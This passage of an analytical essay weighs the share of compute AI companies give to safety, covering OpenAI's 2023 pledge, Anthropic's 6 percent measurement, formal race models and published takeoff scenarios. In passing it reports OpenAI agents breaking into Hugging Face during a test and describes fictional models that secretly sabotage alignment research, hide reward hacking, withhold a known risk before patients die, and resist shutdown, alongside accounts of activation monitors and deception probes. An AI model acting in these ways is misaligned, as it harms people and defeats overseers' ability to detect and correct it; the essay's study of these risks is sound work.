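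The missing total matters here too. If compute was tripling every year, OpenAI had about two and a half times as much in May 2024 as when it made the pledge. If the team had 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute by then, that would equal 2.5 to 5 percent of the 2023 compute, and the top of that range would satisfy the "5 percent a year" reading. If the 1 to 2 percent refers to the 2023 compute instead, it fits only the schedule that leaves most of the pledged compute to the fourth year. Either way, the team had at most a quarter of what "20 percent each year" would have given it, which agrees with Kahn's sources.

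Accounting for the age of the hardware could lower the figure further. Newer chips do several times as much work as older ones, so a team with 2 percent of the chips, all of them old, has less than 2 percent of the computing power.

Altman also told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. The "safety-adjacent" category makes a company-wide share hard to interpret, because it could include a lot of ordinary product development.

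Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified on May 7, 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but her testimony as reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026) included no figure for the safety teams' compute. Musk, who cofounded the company, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission. Campbell said that OpenAI had broken up both her team and the Superalignment team, and that it would be difficult to achieve the mission without such work. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that developing commercial AI products takes a lot of compute, but said that the mission did not necessarily need it. Her reported testimony also placed the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024. Kahn's Fortune article, published within days of the event, is more reliable on the date.

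Sutskever also brought up the team when he testified the following Monday, according to AI News (2026). ABC News reported that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026). Because the pledge was never the subject of the case, the verdict does not establish whether OpenAI kept it.

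### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new figure for safety's share of its compute since August 2024. It has published other safety figures, one of which is also 20 percent.

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI described a new system for monitoring its models. Detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to AI agents that investigate further. OpenAI estimated that this adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the inference it monitors. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* presented the 20 percent in its headline as a share of companies' resources, but the article explained that OpenAI was not claiming to spend 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers on alignment.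 If the monitored work uses a tenth of OpenAI's compute, for example, the monitoring uses about 2 percent of the company's total. The monitoring may be worthwhile, but its purpose is to catch bad behavior, and it does not otherwise advance the methods for aligning superintelligence that the 2023 pledge was meant to support.

In *Research acceleration*, an update from late 2026, OpenAI reported that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. New hires and transfers from other work contributed, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face incident. This increase is the best public sign that OpenAI's priorities have shifted, but without the starting level, we can't calculate the share of workweeks spent on safety. If safety had 10 percent of the workweeks in January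 and everything else grew by 30 percent, its share in September would be about 13 percent.

Workweeks also leave out AI labor, which is growing faster. According to the same update, the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at customer prices in October, 62 percent more than in September. Over 21 working days, that comes to about $50,000. Safety researchers' share of this AI labor, and of the compute for the experiments it runs, would be closer to what the 2023 pledge covered than any count of human workweeks.

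OpenAI has also given safety work more time. In the summer of 2026, it stopped reinforcement learning on Astra, its most capable model line, for two weeks. The pause covered only part of OpenAI's research, and even switching every research chip to safety for those two weeks would have used only about 4 percent of a year's research compute. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it was pacing the development and release of its models, and that it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior during training, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

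InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman went further around the start of December, proposing shared standards under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. Such a rule doesn't need to specify a percentage. If companies follow it, capability work waits until the safety work is done, so the share given to safety rises as far as necessary. However, the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits, and OpenAI wants to base them on a measure of its models that outsiders cannot currently verify.

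## How much do AI companies devote to safety now, and what pushes the figure down?

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety. No other frontier developer appears to have published a similar measurement. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent isn't directly comparable because it covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

The figure is low partly because Anthropic counted borderline work as capability research and because training a frontier model takes far more compute than most safety research. Neither reason has much to do with priorities. Competition may also lower the figure, since in formal models of AI races it can leave every developer devoting a smaller share to safety than they would all prefer.

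### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic published the figure on September 17, 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which also covers how much research Claude leads and how Anthropic oversees its agents. Anthropic wants other developers to publish the same measurements. Five days before the post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow frontier development together.

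The sample week ran from July 13 to July 20. The total was the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, excluding compute that serves customers. Work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation counted as safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted compute as capability work when that compute advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This rule could have lowered the figure a lot. If 10 percent of the week's research compute went to work that served both purposes, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, the share would be 16 percent with all of that work counted as safety and 11 percent with half of it counted. Outsiders don't know how much compute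 the rule affected.

Even with this rule, the true share could be below 6 percent. The figure counts in full any work that Anthropic judged to be mainly about safety, even if that work also makes models more capable. It also includes evaluation, much of which a developer would do anyway to sell its products.

One week is also a small sample. A safety team that uses the same number of chips every week would have a smaller share during a giant training run. Anthropic chose the week, the definitions and the method, and no outside auditor checked the result. The company plans to publish the figures regularly, which would show whether July was typical.

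Safety gets a smaller share of all compute than of research compute. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier lab, which spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers. If Anthropic divides its compute the same way, and everything else counts as research, then safety got about 4.4 percent of the total. The hypothetical company in Dean and Larsen's proposal is close to this, giving other research 4 percent of all its compute, or 5.9 percent of its research compute.

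### Where the 12 percent figure comes from

Anthropic also reported a figure of 12 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. According to Soni, safety work used 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out. Mint, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agree. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety's share.

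The first reading is very probably correct. The accounts that support it appeared within days of Anthropic's post, while EconoTimes published its version more than five weeks later. Bloomberg's report, Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, also fits the first reading, since it gives safety 6 to 12 percent "depending on the type of research being done". However, the report misleadingly describes the total as Anthropic's computing resources and the work as safety monitoring.

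If safety got 12 percent of AI-driven compute and 6 percent of all research compute, AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of the total. Otherwise, its safety work alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. The table shows what the two figures imply about safety's share of Anthropic's other research compute, depending on how much of the total was AI-driven.

| AI-driven research, as a share of research compute | Safety's part of AI-driven research, as a share of all research compute | Safety's share of the remaining research |
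|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 3% | 4% |
| 40% | 4.8% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% | 0% |

The two figures probably differ because people still direct the largest training runs, which are capability work, so those runs count toward the 6 percent figure but not the 12 percent figure. The difference does not show that Claude prefers safety work or that Anthropic gives agents to its safety teams first.

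The gap between the two figures also means safety's overall share could rise without any change in priorities. Suppose AI-driven research is a quarter of the total, and safety gets 12 percent of it and 4 percent of the rest. If AI-driven research grew to half of the total and those two shares stayed the same, safety's overall share would rise from 6 to 8 percent.

The 12 percent may cover only the compute that runs the agents, not the experiments they launch. If so, safety's share of the experiments could be considerably smaller. AI 2027 forecast that a leading company would devote several times as much compute to experiments as to running its AI researchers.

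### Does safety research need less compute?

Anthropic's main caveat is that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute given to safety doesn't directly measure a company's effort. Business Today similarly reports that some safety research relies more on human expertise.

Differences in compute use per researcher could greatly lower safety's share of compute. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 300 capability researchers, and each capability researcher uses five times as much compute, counting the big training runs. Safety then has 25 percent of the researchers but 6.25 percent of the compute, so the company could report Anthropic's figure even though a quarter of its researchers work on safety. This is only one of many possibilities, because Anthropic's actual staff ratio can't be worked out from its compute figures.

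A low share of compute for safety can be reasonable as long as people do the research and lack experiments worth running. That justification weakens as AI does more of the work, because extra compute can then provide extra researchers. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents, which made progress on the weak-supervisor problem for about $18,000 of compute, shows that some safety research can already use more compute in this way. A low share can also reflect a company's decision not to provide more, as when OpenAI's Superalignment team asked for more compute than it received.

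Extra compute would help some kinds of safety research more than others. Testing a training method at full scale takes a lot of compute, and reading a large model's internals for signs of deception may too. Working out what a convincing argument for a model's safety would look like takes much less. A single percentage doesn't show these differences, and a company could raise its safety share by funding whichever safety projects use the most chips.

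### How much research does Claude lead, and how fast is it going?

AI labor will matter more to the safety share as Claude does more of the research. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then graded the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

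The result therefore depends on Claude's judgment of Claude's work, and Anthropic acknowledged that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a problem. The tasks also came from July 2026, while Anthropic's chart starts in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, so the earlier readings are only as reliable as the July tasks are representative of what Anthropic was working on then. The rise from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August is steep enough that moderate errors would not reverse it, but they could easily change the 26 percent figure.

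The index also does not separate safety work from capability work. If Claude led, for example, 40 percent of capability research and 10 percent of safety research, the two would be speeding up at very different rates, and a combined number would hide the difference. Anthropic could apply the same method to each kind of work separately, which would be more useful for judging whether safety is keeping up.

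METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed about 15 staff. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated their own speed-up from the newest model at up to 12 times, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae. Employees put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

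METR acknowledged that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and might overstate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that outsiders who look only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed, but that the case for acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

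METR measured the pace of capability progress but did not estimate whether safety research had sped up as much. If it had, a 6 percent share would still produce as much safety progress per unit of capability progress as before. If safety research had not sped up at all, a company that gave safety 6 percent before the acceleration would, by the simple arithmetic from earlier, need to give it about 11 percent now to restore the old ratio. Over METR's range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, the required share is about 8 to 16 percent.

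Safety research has probably sped up somewhat, so these are upper estimates. But it may have sped up less than capability research, whose results are easier to measure. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop capability progress over the next 12 months, although it was not confident. If METR is right, a share that was adequate in July 2026 may not be adequate a year later.

### What do the other companies publish?

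OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) do not appear to publish the share of their compute that goes to safety. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from two proposals that would make little sense if companies already reported this routinely. In November 2026, Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* proposed that frontier companies start regularly reporting how they use their compute, including how much goes to safety, and have third-party auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen made the same proposal eight days later.

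Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text. This helps outsiders track how fast capabilities are improving, but not the company's safety work. OpenAI has also reported how much its safety workweeks grew, but not the level they started from.

Outside researchers have had more success estimating companies' total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI each use in total for research, training and inference. With these estimates, a reader could convert a safety share given as a percentage of all compute into a number of chips. But only people inside a company can see how it divides compute between safety and capability.

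The best-known outside estimate, from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024), is that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. This covers research from universities and companies around the world, so it is a poor guide to any one developer. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep capability results secret, so safety could be a much larger share of a lab's publications than of its work. Dividing the number of safety researchers by a company's total staff makes safety's share look small, because the total includes sales staff and lawyers. An estimate of spending would need the company's own accounts of which projects count as safety.

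### How a race can shrink the share

A developer that moves compute from capability research to safety research reaches the next capability level later. If a rival gets there first, the developer may lose customers, influence over how people use AI, and, in the most extreme case, any say in what happens next. Making its own systems safe also doesn't make the rival's systems safe. Each developer may therefore devote a smaller share of its compute to safety than it would without rivals.

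Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gave an early formal version of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

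Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that raises its safety level slightly is more likely to build a safe AI if it wins, but less likely to win. With n teams, the two effects balance at

s = μ/(n·e)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 percent. A larger μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners, so the teams can afford more safety. If e is close to 0, each team cares little about who wins, and they all choose full safety.

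If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can raise its safety level only until the runner-up would rather gamble on winning than accept the leader's victory. That happens at s = Δ/e, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. When the top two teams are nearly level, the leader can therefore maintain almost no safety. With the same values as before, averaging over all possible leads gives a disaster risk of 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five, which makes the race more dangerous than when the teams knew less about one another.

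This result bears on what the companies choose to publish. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's cofounders, defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details risked being "a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing perplexity figures shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Such openness would be harmful in the model, but the model doesn't let the teams make agreements, which are the main reason to share this kind of information.

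The model's weakest assumption is that safety only slows a team down, because a lack of safety can also cause delays. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A developer that expects incidents like this has a reason to spend on safety even if it cares only about winning. But that reason applies mostly to failures that become visible early, and much less to an AI that behaves well until it is too powerful to stop.

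### Splitting resources between speed and safety

The safety level in *Racing to the Precipice* is abstract, and a level of 0.5 would be hard to translate into a number of chips. More recent models make the division of resources explicit. As Gan describes it, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) study a race in which firms, or a single planner acting for everyone, choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Because the planner doesn't care which firm wins, the difference between its choice and the firms' choices is the effect of competition.

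A simple example with invented numbers shows how a race of this type produces the effect. Two developers, A and B, have equal compute and care only about winning with a safe AI. Each splits its compute between safety and capability. A developer's odds of finishing first are the cube of its speed relative to its rival's, so having 10 percent more capability compute than its rival gives it odds of about 4 to 3. The probability that the winner's AI is safe is the winner's safety share raised to the power 0.1, so a share of 6.25 percent gives a 76 percent chance of a safe AI, and 20 percent gives 85 percent.

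| Safety shares | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 6.25% | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| A 20%, B 6.25% | 33% | 47% | 21% |
| Both 20% | 43% | 43% | 15% |

If A alone raises its share from 6.25 to 20 percent, its chance of winning safely falls from 38 to 33 percent. If both raise their shares to 20 percent, each has a 43 percent chance, but either can then increase its chance to 47 percent by going back to 6.25. Both therefore stay at 6.25 percent, where neither can gain by changing its share alone, even though both would do better if both were at 20.

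The exponents here come from working backward from a share close to Anthropic's 6 percent, so the example shows how competition could produce such a share, without being evidence that it did. It is more useful for seeing what might change the outcome:

- If each developer valued the other's safe victory half as much as its own, both would choose about 12 percent. If they valued it 90 percent as much, they would choose 40 percent.
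- With five developers instead of two, the share would fall only to 4 percent. Adding rivals matters less here than how much the developers mind losing to one another.
- If finishing first depended less on speed, so that the odds were simply proportional to it, two developers would choose about 17 percent.

In this example, a planner would give nearly everything to safety if delay did no harm. That assumption is unrealistic, because waiting for better AI would, for instance, delay cures for diseases. A planner who counted such harms would give safety a smaller share, though probably still a larger one than the firms do. How much larger depends on how harmful the delay is.

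The least realistic assumption in this kind of race is that each developer chooses its safety share only once. OpenAI, for example, reassessed its research groups' compute every quarter. Developers that choose repeatedly can respond to each other, so A might keep a 20 percent safety share as long as B does and drop back if B drops back. This can sustain larger shares without outside enforcement if each developer can see what the other is doing. It works less well toward the end of a takeoff, when a developer that breaks the arrangement may win before its rival can respond.

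### When compute costs money

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) adds the price of compute. In its model, developers buy compute and split it between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which decides how they do against their rivals. The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so the paper uses numerical methods to find the combinations of choices where no developer would want to change its own choice if the others kept theirs.

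In the model, when the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a race safer only if performance scales faster with compute than safety does. Suppose that halving a developer's compute cuts performance by 40 percent and safety by 10 percent. The developers then build weaker systems with nearly as much safety work behind them. If the percentages were swapped, making compute more expensive would mostly reduce safety. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can also make the chance of disaster as low as one likes, presumably because a developer with a secure lead has little reason to neglect safety.

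The model's predictions depend on how fast safety and performance each scale with compute, and nobody has measured this well for safety. This is the weakest part of the model, and a policymaker who guesses wrong about it could choose a policy that makes the race more dangerous.

### Do race models explain the low figure?

The best evidence that competition affects Anthropic's share is the company's statement that it would expect its measurements to shift if companies coordinated on pacing the frontier. This suggests that it would divide its resources differently if it had less to fear from rivals. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, Amodei proposed slowing the improvement of models without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI, so he evidently sees both as limits on what Anthropic should do alone. But a company might also blame its rivals for a choice it would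 have made anyway, and a single measurement from one week can't show which explanation is right.

Comparing companies would help show what keeps the share low. If competition is the main cause, we would expect developers to raise the share as their lead grows, and a company far behind to give safety the least. If the main cause is a shortage of useful safety experiments, we would expect the share to rise as AI agents get better at alignment research, whatever rivals do. Testing either prediction would take several years of figures from several companies, and so far only one week of figures from one company is available.

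Race models with only two uses of compute also leave out customers. Anthropic describes its compute as a single pool that it can move between research, model development, customers and internal use, according to a company filing that Gan quotes. It could therefore give safety more compute without slowing capability research, by serving fewer customers. That would reduce the revenue that pays for later compute, so it might eventually slow the company. Gan's model of a single developer compares taking compute for safety from capability research with taking it from customers.

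## What shares do published scenarios assume?

In a race model, the developer's safety share is a result of the mathematics, but the writer of a detailed takeoff scenario has to choose it. Most of the chosen shares are small, from about 1 to 9 percent of a company's compute. One fictional company reaches 20 percent, but only after the US government starts overseeing it.

The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027 with a series of models, Agent-1 to Agent-4. In October it has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, which may be working against it. The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which AI takes over, and a "slowdown" ending, in which people keep control. Footnotes by Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how OpenBrain divides its staff.

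The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026, signed "Steven") retells the same year with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down.

The table lists the shares in both scenarios. The last column shows each stated share multiplied by the fraction of the company's compute it applies to.

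| Source | Company and time in the story | Stated share | Of which total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, compute supplement (April 2025) | Leading company, 2024 | Alignment, 5% | Internal workloads | 1.3% |
| Same | Leading company, 2025 | Alignment, 4% | Internal workloads | 1.1% |
| Same | OpenBrain, 2026 | Alignment, 3% | Internal workloads | 0.9% |
| Same | OpenBrain, 2027, if it races | Alignment, 3% | Internal workloads | 1.4%, rising to 1.9% |
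| Kokotajlo and Lifland, footnotes (April 2025) | OpenBrain, January 2027 | Alignment, 5% (10 of 200) | Researchers with access to the newest model | – |
| AI Futures Project, rival-companies scenario (2026) | NeuroMorph, before mid-2027 | Safety, 4% | Compute | 4% |
| Same | NeuroMorph, July–August 2027 | Safety, 9% | Compute | 9% |
| Same | Elaris Labs, November 2027 | Alignment and control, 20% | The company's compute, or the nation's | 20%, on the first reading |

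### OpenBrain's 3 percent

AI 2027 doesn't state what share of OpenBrain's compute goes to alignment at any point in its main story before the October decision. It does say that in June 2027 the company uses 6 percent of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25 percent for experiments.

The 3 percent comes from the compute supplement, in which Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's authors, divided the chips of the leading company, OpenBrain, among their uses. It is a share of internal workloads (generating synthetic data, running experiments and running AI researchers), which exclude training runs and customers' requests. Internal workloads take 63 percent of OpenBrain's compute in the last quarter of 2027, so alignment gets about 1.9 percent of the total (0.63 × 0.03).

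Dean called this part of the supplement a best guess. He explained each of the other uses of compute, but not why alignment should get 3 percent or why its share should fall from 5 percent. He based his figures for late 2027 on the assumption that OpenBrain keeps racing, so they don't apply to the slowdown ending.

Alignment compute can grow a lot even as its share falls. By Dean's figures, it goes from about 3,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 280,000 at the end of 2027, which is more than the 250,000 the whole company used in 2024.

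If alignment gets 3 percent of OpenBrain's AI researchers, 7,500 copies of Agent-3 work on it in June 2027. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, only ten of the 200 OpenBrain researchers who know about the newest models work on alignment, so each would direct 750 copies. These researchers can run experiments quickly, but they can't trust Agent-3 to tell good solutions from ones that only look good, so human judgment limits their progress. Raising alignment's share to 20 percent of AI labor would give each person 5,000 copies to direct but would do little about this problem.

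Other parts of the plot also make the outcome depend less on alignment's share. Agent-3 is worse at alignment research than at capability research, partly because OpenBrain trained it on much more of the latter. By September, Agent-4 does much of the research and is secretly misaligned. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that it thinks might succeed or expose it, and does the rest properly. If OpenBrain tripled alignment's share at that point, most of the extra compute would go to research that Agent-4 did not see as a threat. In the story, OpenBrain is following the plan that Leike and Sutskever wrote for OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2023.

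Dean counted monitoring separately, at 2 percent of all compute through 2026 and 3 to 4 percent in 2027. He assumed that a monitoring model needs a tenth as much compute to run as the models it watches and reads about half of their output, so monitoring takes a twentieth of their compute. But OpenBrain uses only 19 percent of its compute for customers and AI researchers at the end of 2027, and a twentieth of that is about 1 percent, not the 4 percent in his table. If monitoring counts as safety work, the total for alignment and monitoring at that point is about 5.9 percent of OpenBrain's compute using Dean's 4 percent, or about 2.9 percent using 1 percent.

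### What changes in the slowdown ending

In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The scenario describes what follows in terms of people, models and chips, and gives no new percentage for alignment.

OpenBrain changes its staff first, bringing in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its alignment expertise by five. If the number of alignment researchers rises from 10 to 50 and the other 190 researchers stay, alignment's share of the researchers rises from 5 to about 21 percent. Hundreds more join by January 2028, which would make alignment researchers the majority under the same assumptions.

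The larger team shows that Agent-4 has been hiding its discoveries about how models work, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in plain English so that people can read its plans. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot unnoticed, so the researchers can try different training methods and see which ones give a model the right goals. This work produces Safer-2, which is aligned.

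This slows OpenBrain, because Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold and Safer-1 speeds it up only 20-fold. By the simple arithmetic from earlier, the switch slows capability research as much as taking away 71 percent of its resources would. That figure does not include any change in alignment's share of compute. OpenBrain loses its two-month lead over its Chinese rival and keeps competing only because the President makes the other leading American companies sell it most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

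The good ending therefore depends on the company receiving a large amount of outside compute at the right moment. A company that slowed down without the government's help would be in a much weaker position.

### From 4 to 9 percent at NeuroMorph

NeuroMorph, one of OpenBrain's two American rivals in Steven's scenario, raises its safety share after a fatal accident. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model, Neuro-2, to update the software that dispenses medication. To make the software faster, Neuro-2 removes a safety check that rarely matters, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers read the model's records and find that it had identified the risk but hadn't told the engineers.

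NeuroMorph takes Neuro-2 off the market. Its safety team then finds that a recent drop in detected reward hacking, which means cheating to score well in training, came largely from the model getting better at hiding it. The company responds by raising safety's share of its compute from 4 to 9 percent.

Much of the benefit comes from deception probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag suspicious patterns. They take little compute to run, so NeuroMorph can use them widely. After more alignment training, the company starts using a new model, Neuro-3, internally. Its researchers can't rule out that the new model has only become better at hiding its misalignment, but OpenBrain is pulling ahead, so they go on.

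Raising NeuroMorph's safety share from 4 to 9 percent of compute adds little safety work for a company that has just discovered its model was deceiving it. If the compute comes from capability research, the ratio of safety compute to capability compute rises to about 2.4 times its old level. With square-root returns, that produces about one and a half times as much progress. The higher share also lasts at most three months or so, because Elaris Labs, the other rival, absorbs NeuroMorph in October. Over three months, the extra five percentage points provide as much compute as the old 4 percent would in just under four months.

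In the same scenario, Congress responds to the deaths with a $1.5 billion package for interpretability and control research. Dean forecast that the leading company would spend $30 billion a quarter on compute that summer. If NeuroMorph spent that much, its five extra percentage points would also be worth $1.5 billion every quarter.

Elaris benefits most, using NeuroMorph's interpretability research to train Elara-3 to reason in "neuralese", a form of thought in numbers rather than words that is more efficient but that people can't easily read. Earlier versions of neuralese reasoning had led to misbehavior, which Elara-3 avoids. Elaris's research also speeds up. NeuroMorph's safety spending has therefore improved both alignment and capabilities at Elaris, and a comparison of the two companies' safety shares would show neither effect.

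Elaris's own share appears in the story only in November 2027. By then the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris. More than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3, and alignment and control get 20 percent of the company's compute. Steven's closing summary instead gives the figure as 20 percent of the nation's AI compute. The two figures match only if Elaris holds all of the country's AI compute. In the similar merger in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain ends up with 50 percent of the world's compute, and the United States has about 70 percent. At those shares, 20 percent of the company's compute would be about 14 percent of the nation's.

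The 20 percent also comes too late to explain why the model is aligned, because Steven writes that Elara-3 was already mostly aligned when the government stepped in. The figure makes more sense as a prediction of how much a frightened government might give to alignment.

Steven also wrote, in comments on the scenario, that OpenBrain gave alignment only 3 percent of "their compute". This overlooks Dean's narrower total, by which alignment got less than 2 percent of all compute. Steven used the low figure as a reason not to dwell on competition between the companies, since a share that small had little room to fall.

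### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on July 9, 2026. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles. Governments would ban rapid takeoffs driven by automated AI research, to keep progress closer to its historical pace. Developers would publish what they do in their frontier training data centers, including their alignment techniques. Several companies in several countries would reach similar capability levels. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the compute the other had added since signing.

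An agreement like this would make it much easier to raise the safety share. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US government feels unable to slow down alone because its analysts expect China to continue and gain a dangerous advantage. This is the race from the last section, but between countries. Once both sides accept a limit on the pace, a developer that moves compute from capability research to alignment gives up less, because the limit would have kept it from using all of that compute to go faster.

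By holding capabilities back, the agreement would also give alignment research more time, so a smaller share could provide the same amount of work. At constant compute, ten years at 3 percent provides as much alignment work as one year at 30 percent. The extra time would help most with alignment research that AI labor can't speed up.

Publication would have a less certain effect. Suppose five equal developers each spend 6 percent of their effort on alignment and publish everything they learn. Each can then use alignment research equal to 30 percent of one developer's effort, minus any duplicated work. But they would also publish their architectures and training methods, which would help capability research too. Alignment would advance relative to capabilities only if the agreed limit stopped developers from using the shared capability results to go faster.

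Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier AI research. In a full pause, safety could take all the research compute. If progress instead continues slowly, someone still has to decide how to divide the compute, and the AI Futures Project has proposed numerical splits in separate papers.

### What a story can show about the share

A scenario's writers choose both how much a company spends on alignment and whether its models turn out to be aligned, so the link between the two reflects their judgment. The scenario can't test that judgment.

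In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives alignment the same share in both endings up to October 2027, and the endings differ because of a committee vote. The authors wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful possibility. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that this was harder because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The slowdown ending therefore shows one way things could go well, but it is weak evidence that they would.

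The story also can't show what share would have been enough. By the earlier formula, OpenBrain's failure at 3 percent implies only that alignment needed more than about 0.03 units of work for each unit of capability work. The necessary share could have been 5 percent or 91 percent, and the same race ending would be consistent with either.

Comparing two scenarios doesn't solve the problem, because they differ in several ways at once. Steven also assumed that alignment was slightly easier than in *AI 2027* and that the government responded more competently. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. A more pessimistic colleague could have kept every company's share the same and written a scenario that ends in disaster.

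We can test the prediction of the share itself. Anthropic devoted 6 percent of its research compute to safety in July 2026. That is more than four times the 1.3 percent that Dean's forecast implies for alignment that year with training runs included, though safety is a wider category than alignment. Converted to a share of all compute, Anthropic's figure is probably close to NeuroMorph's 4 percent. Kokotajlo and Lifland had warned that a real company's effort to catch a scheming model could easily be much larger or smaller than OpenBrain's.

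Writing out a scenario month by month also makes it easier to see where a plan would run into trouble. Someone who considers only whether alignment gets 3 or 20 percent could easily miss that OpenBrain has ten people to judge the work of thousands of AI researchers, or that Agent-4 would sabotage the most promising part of that work. These problems are still hypotheses, but researchers can study some of them in real systems, for example by measuring how often people catch deliberate sabotage in an AI's research.

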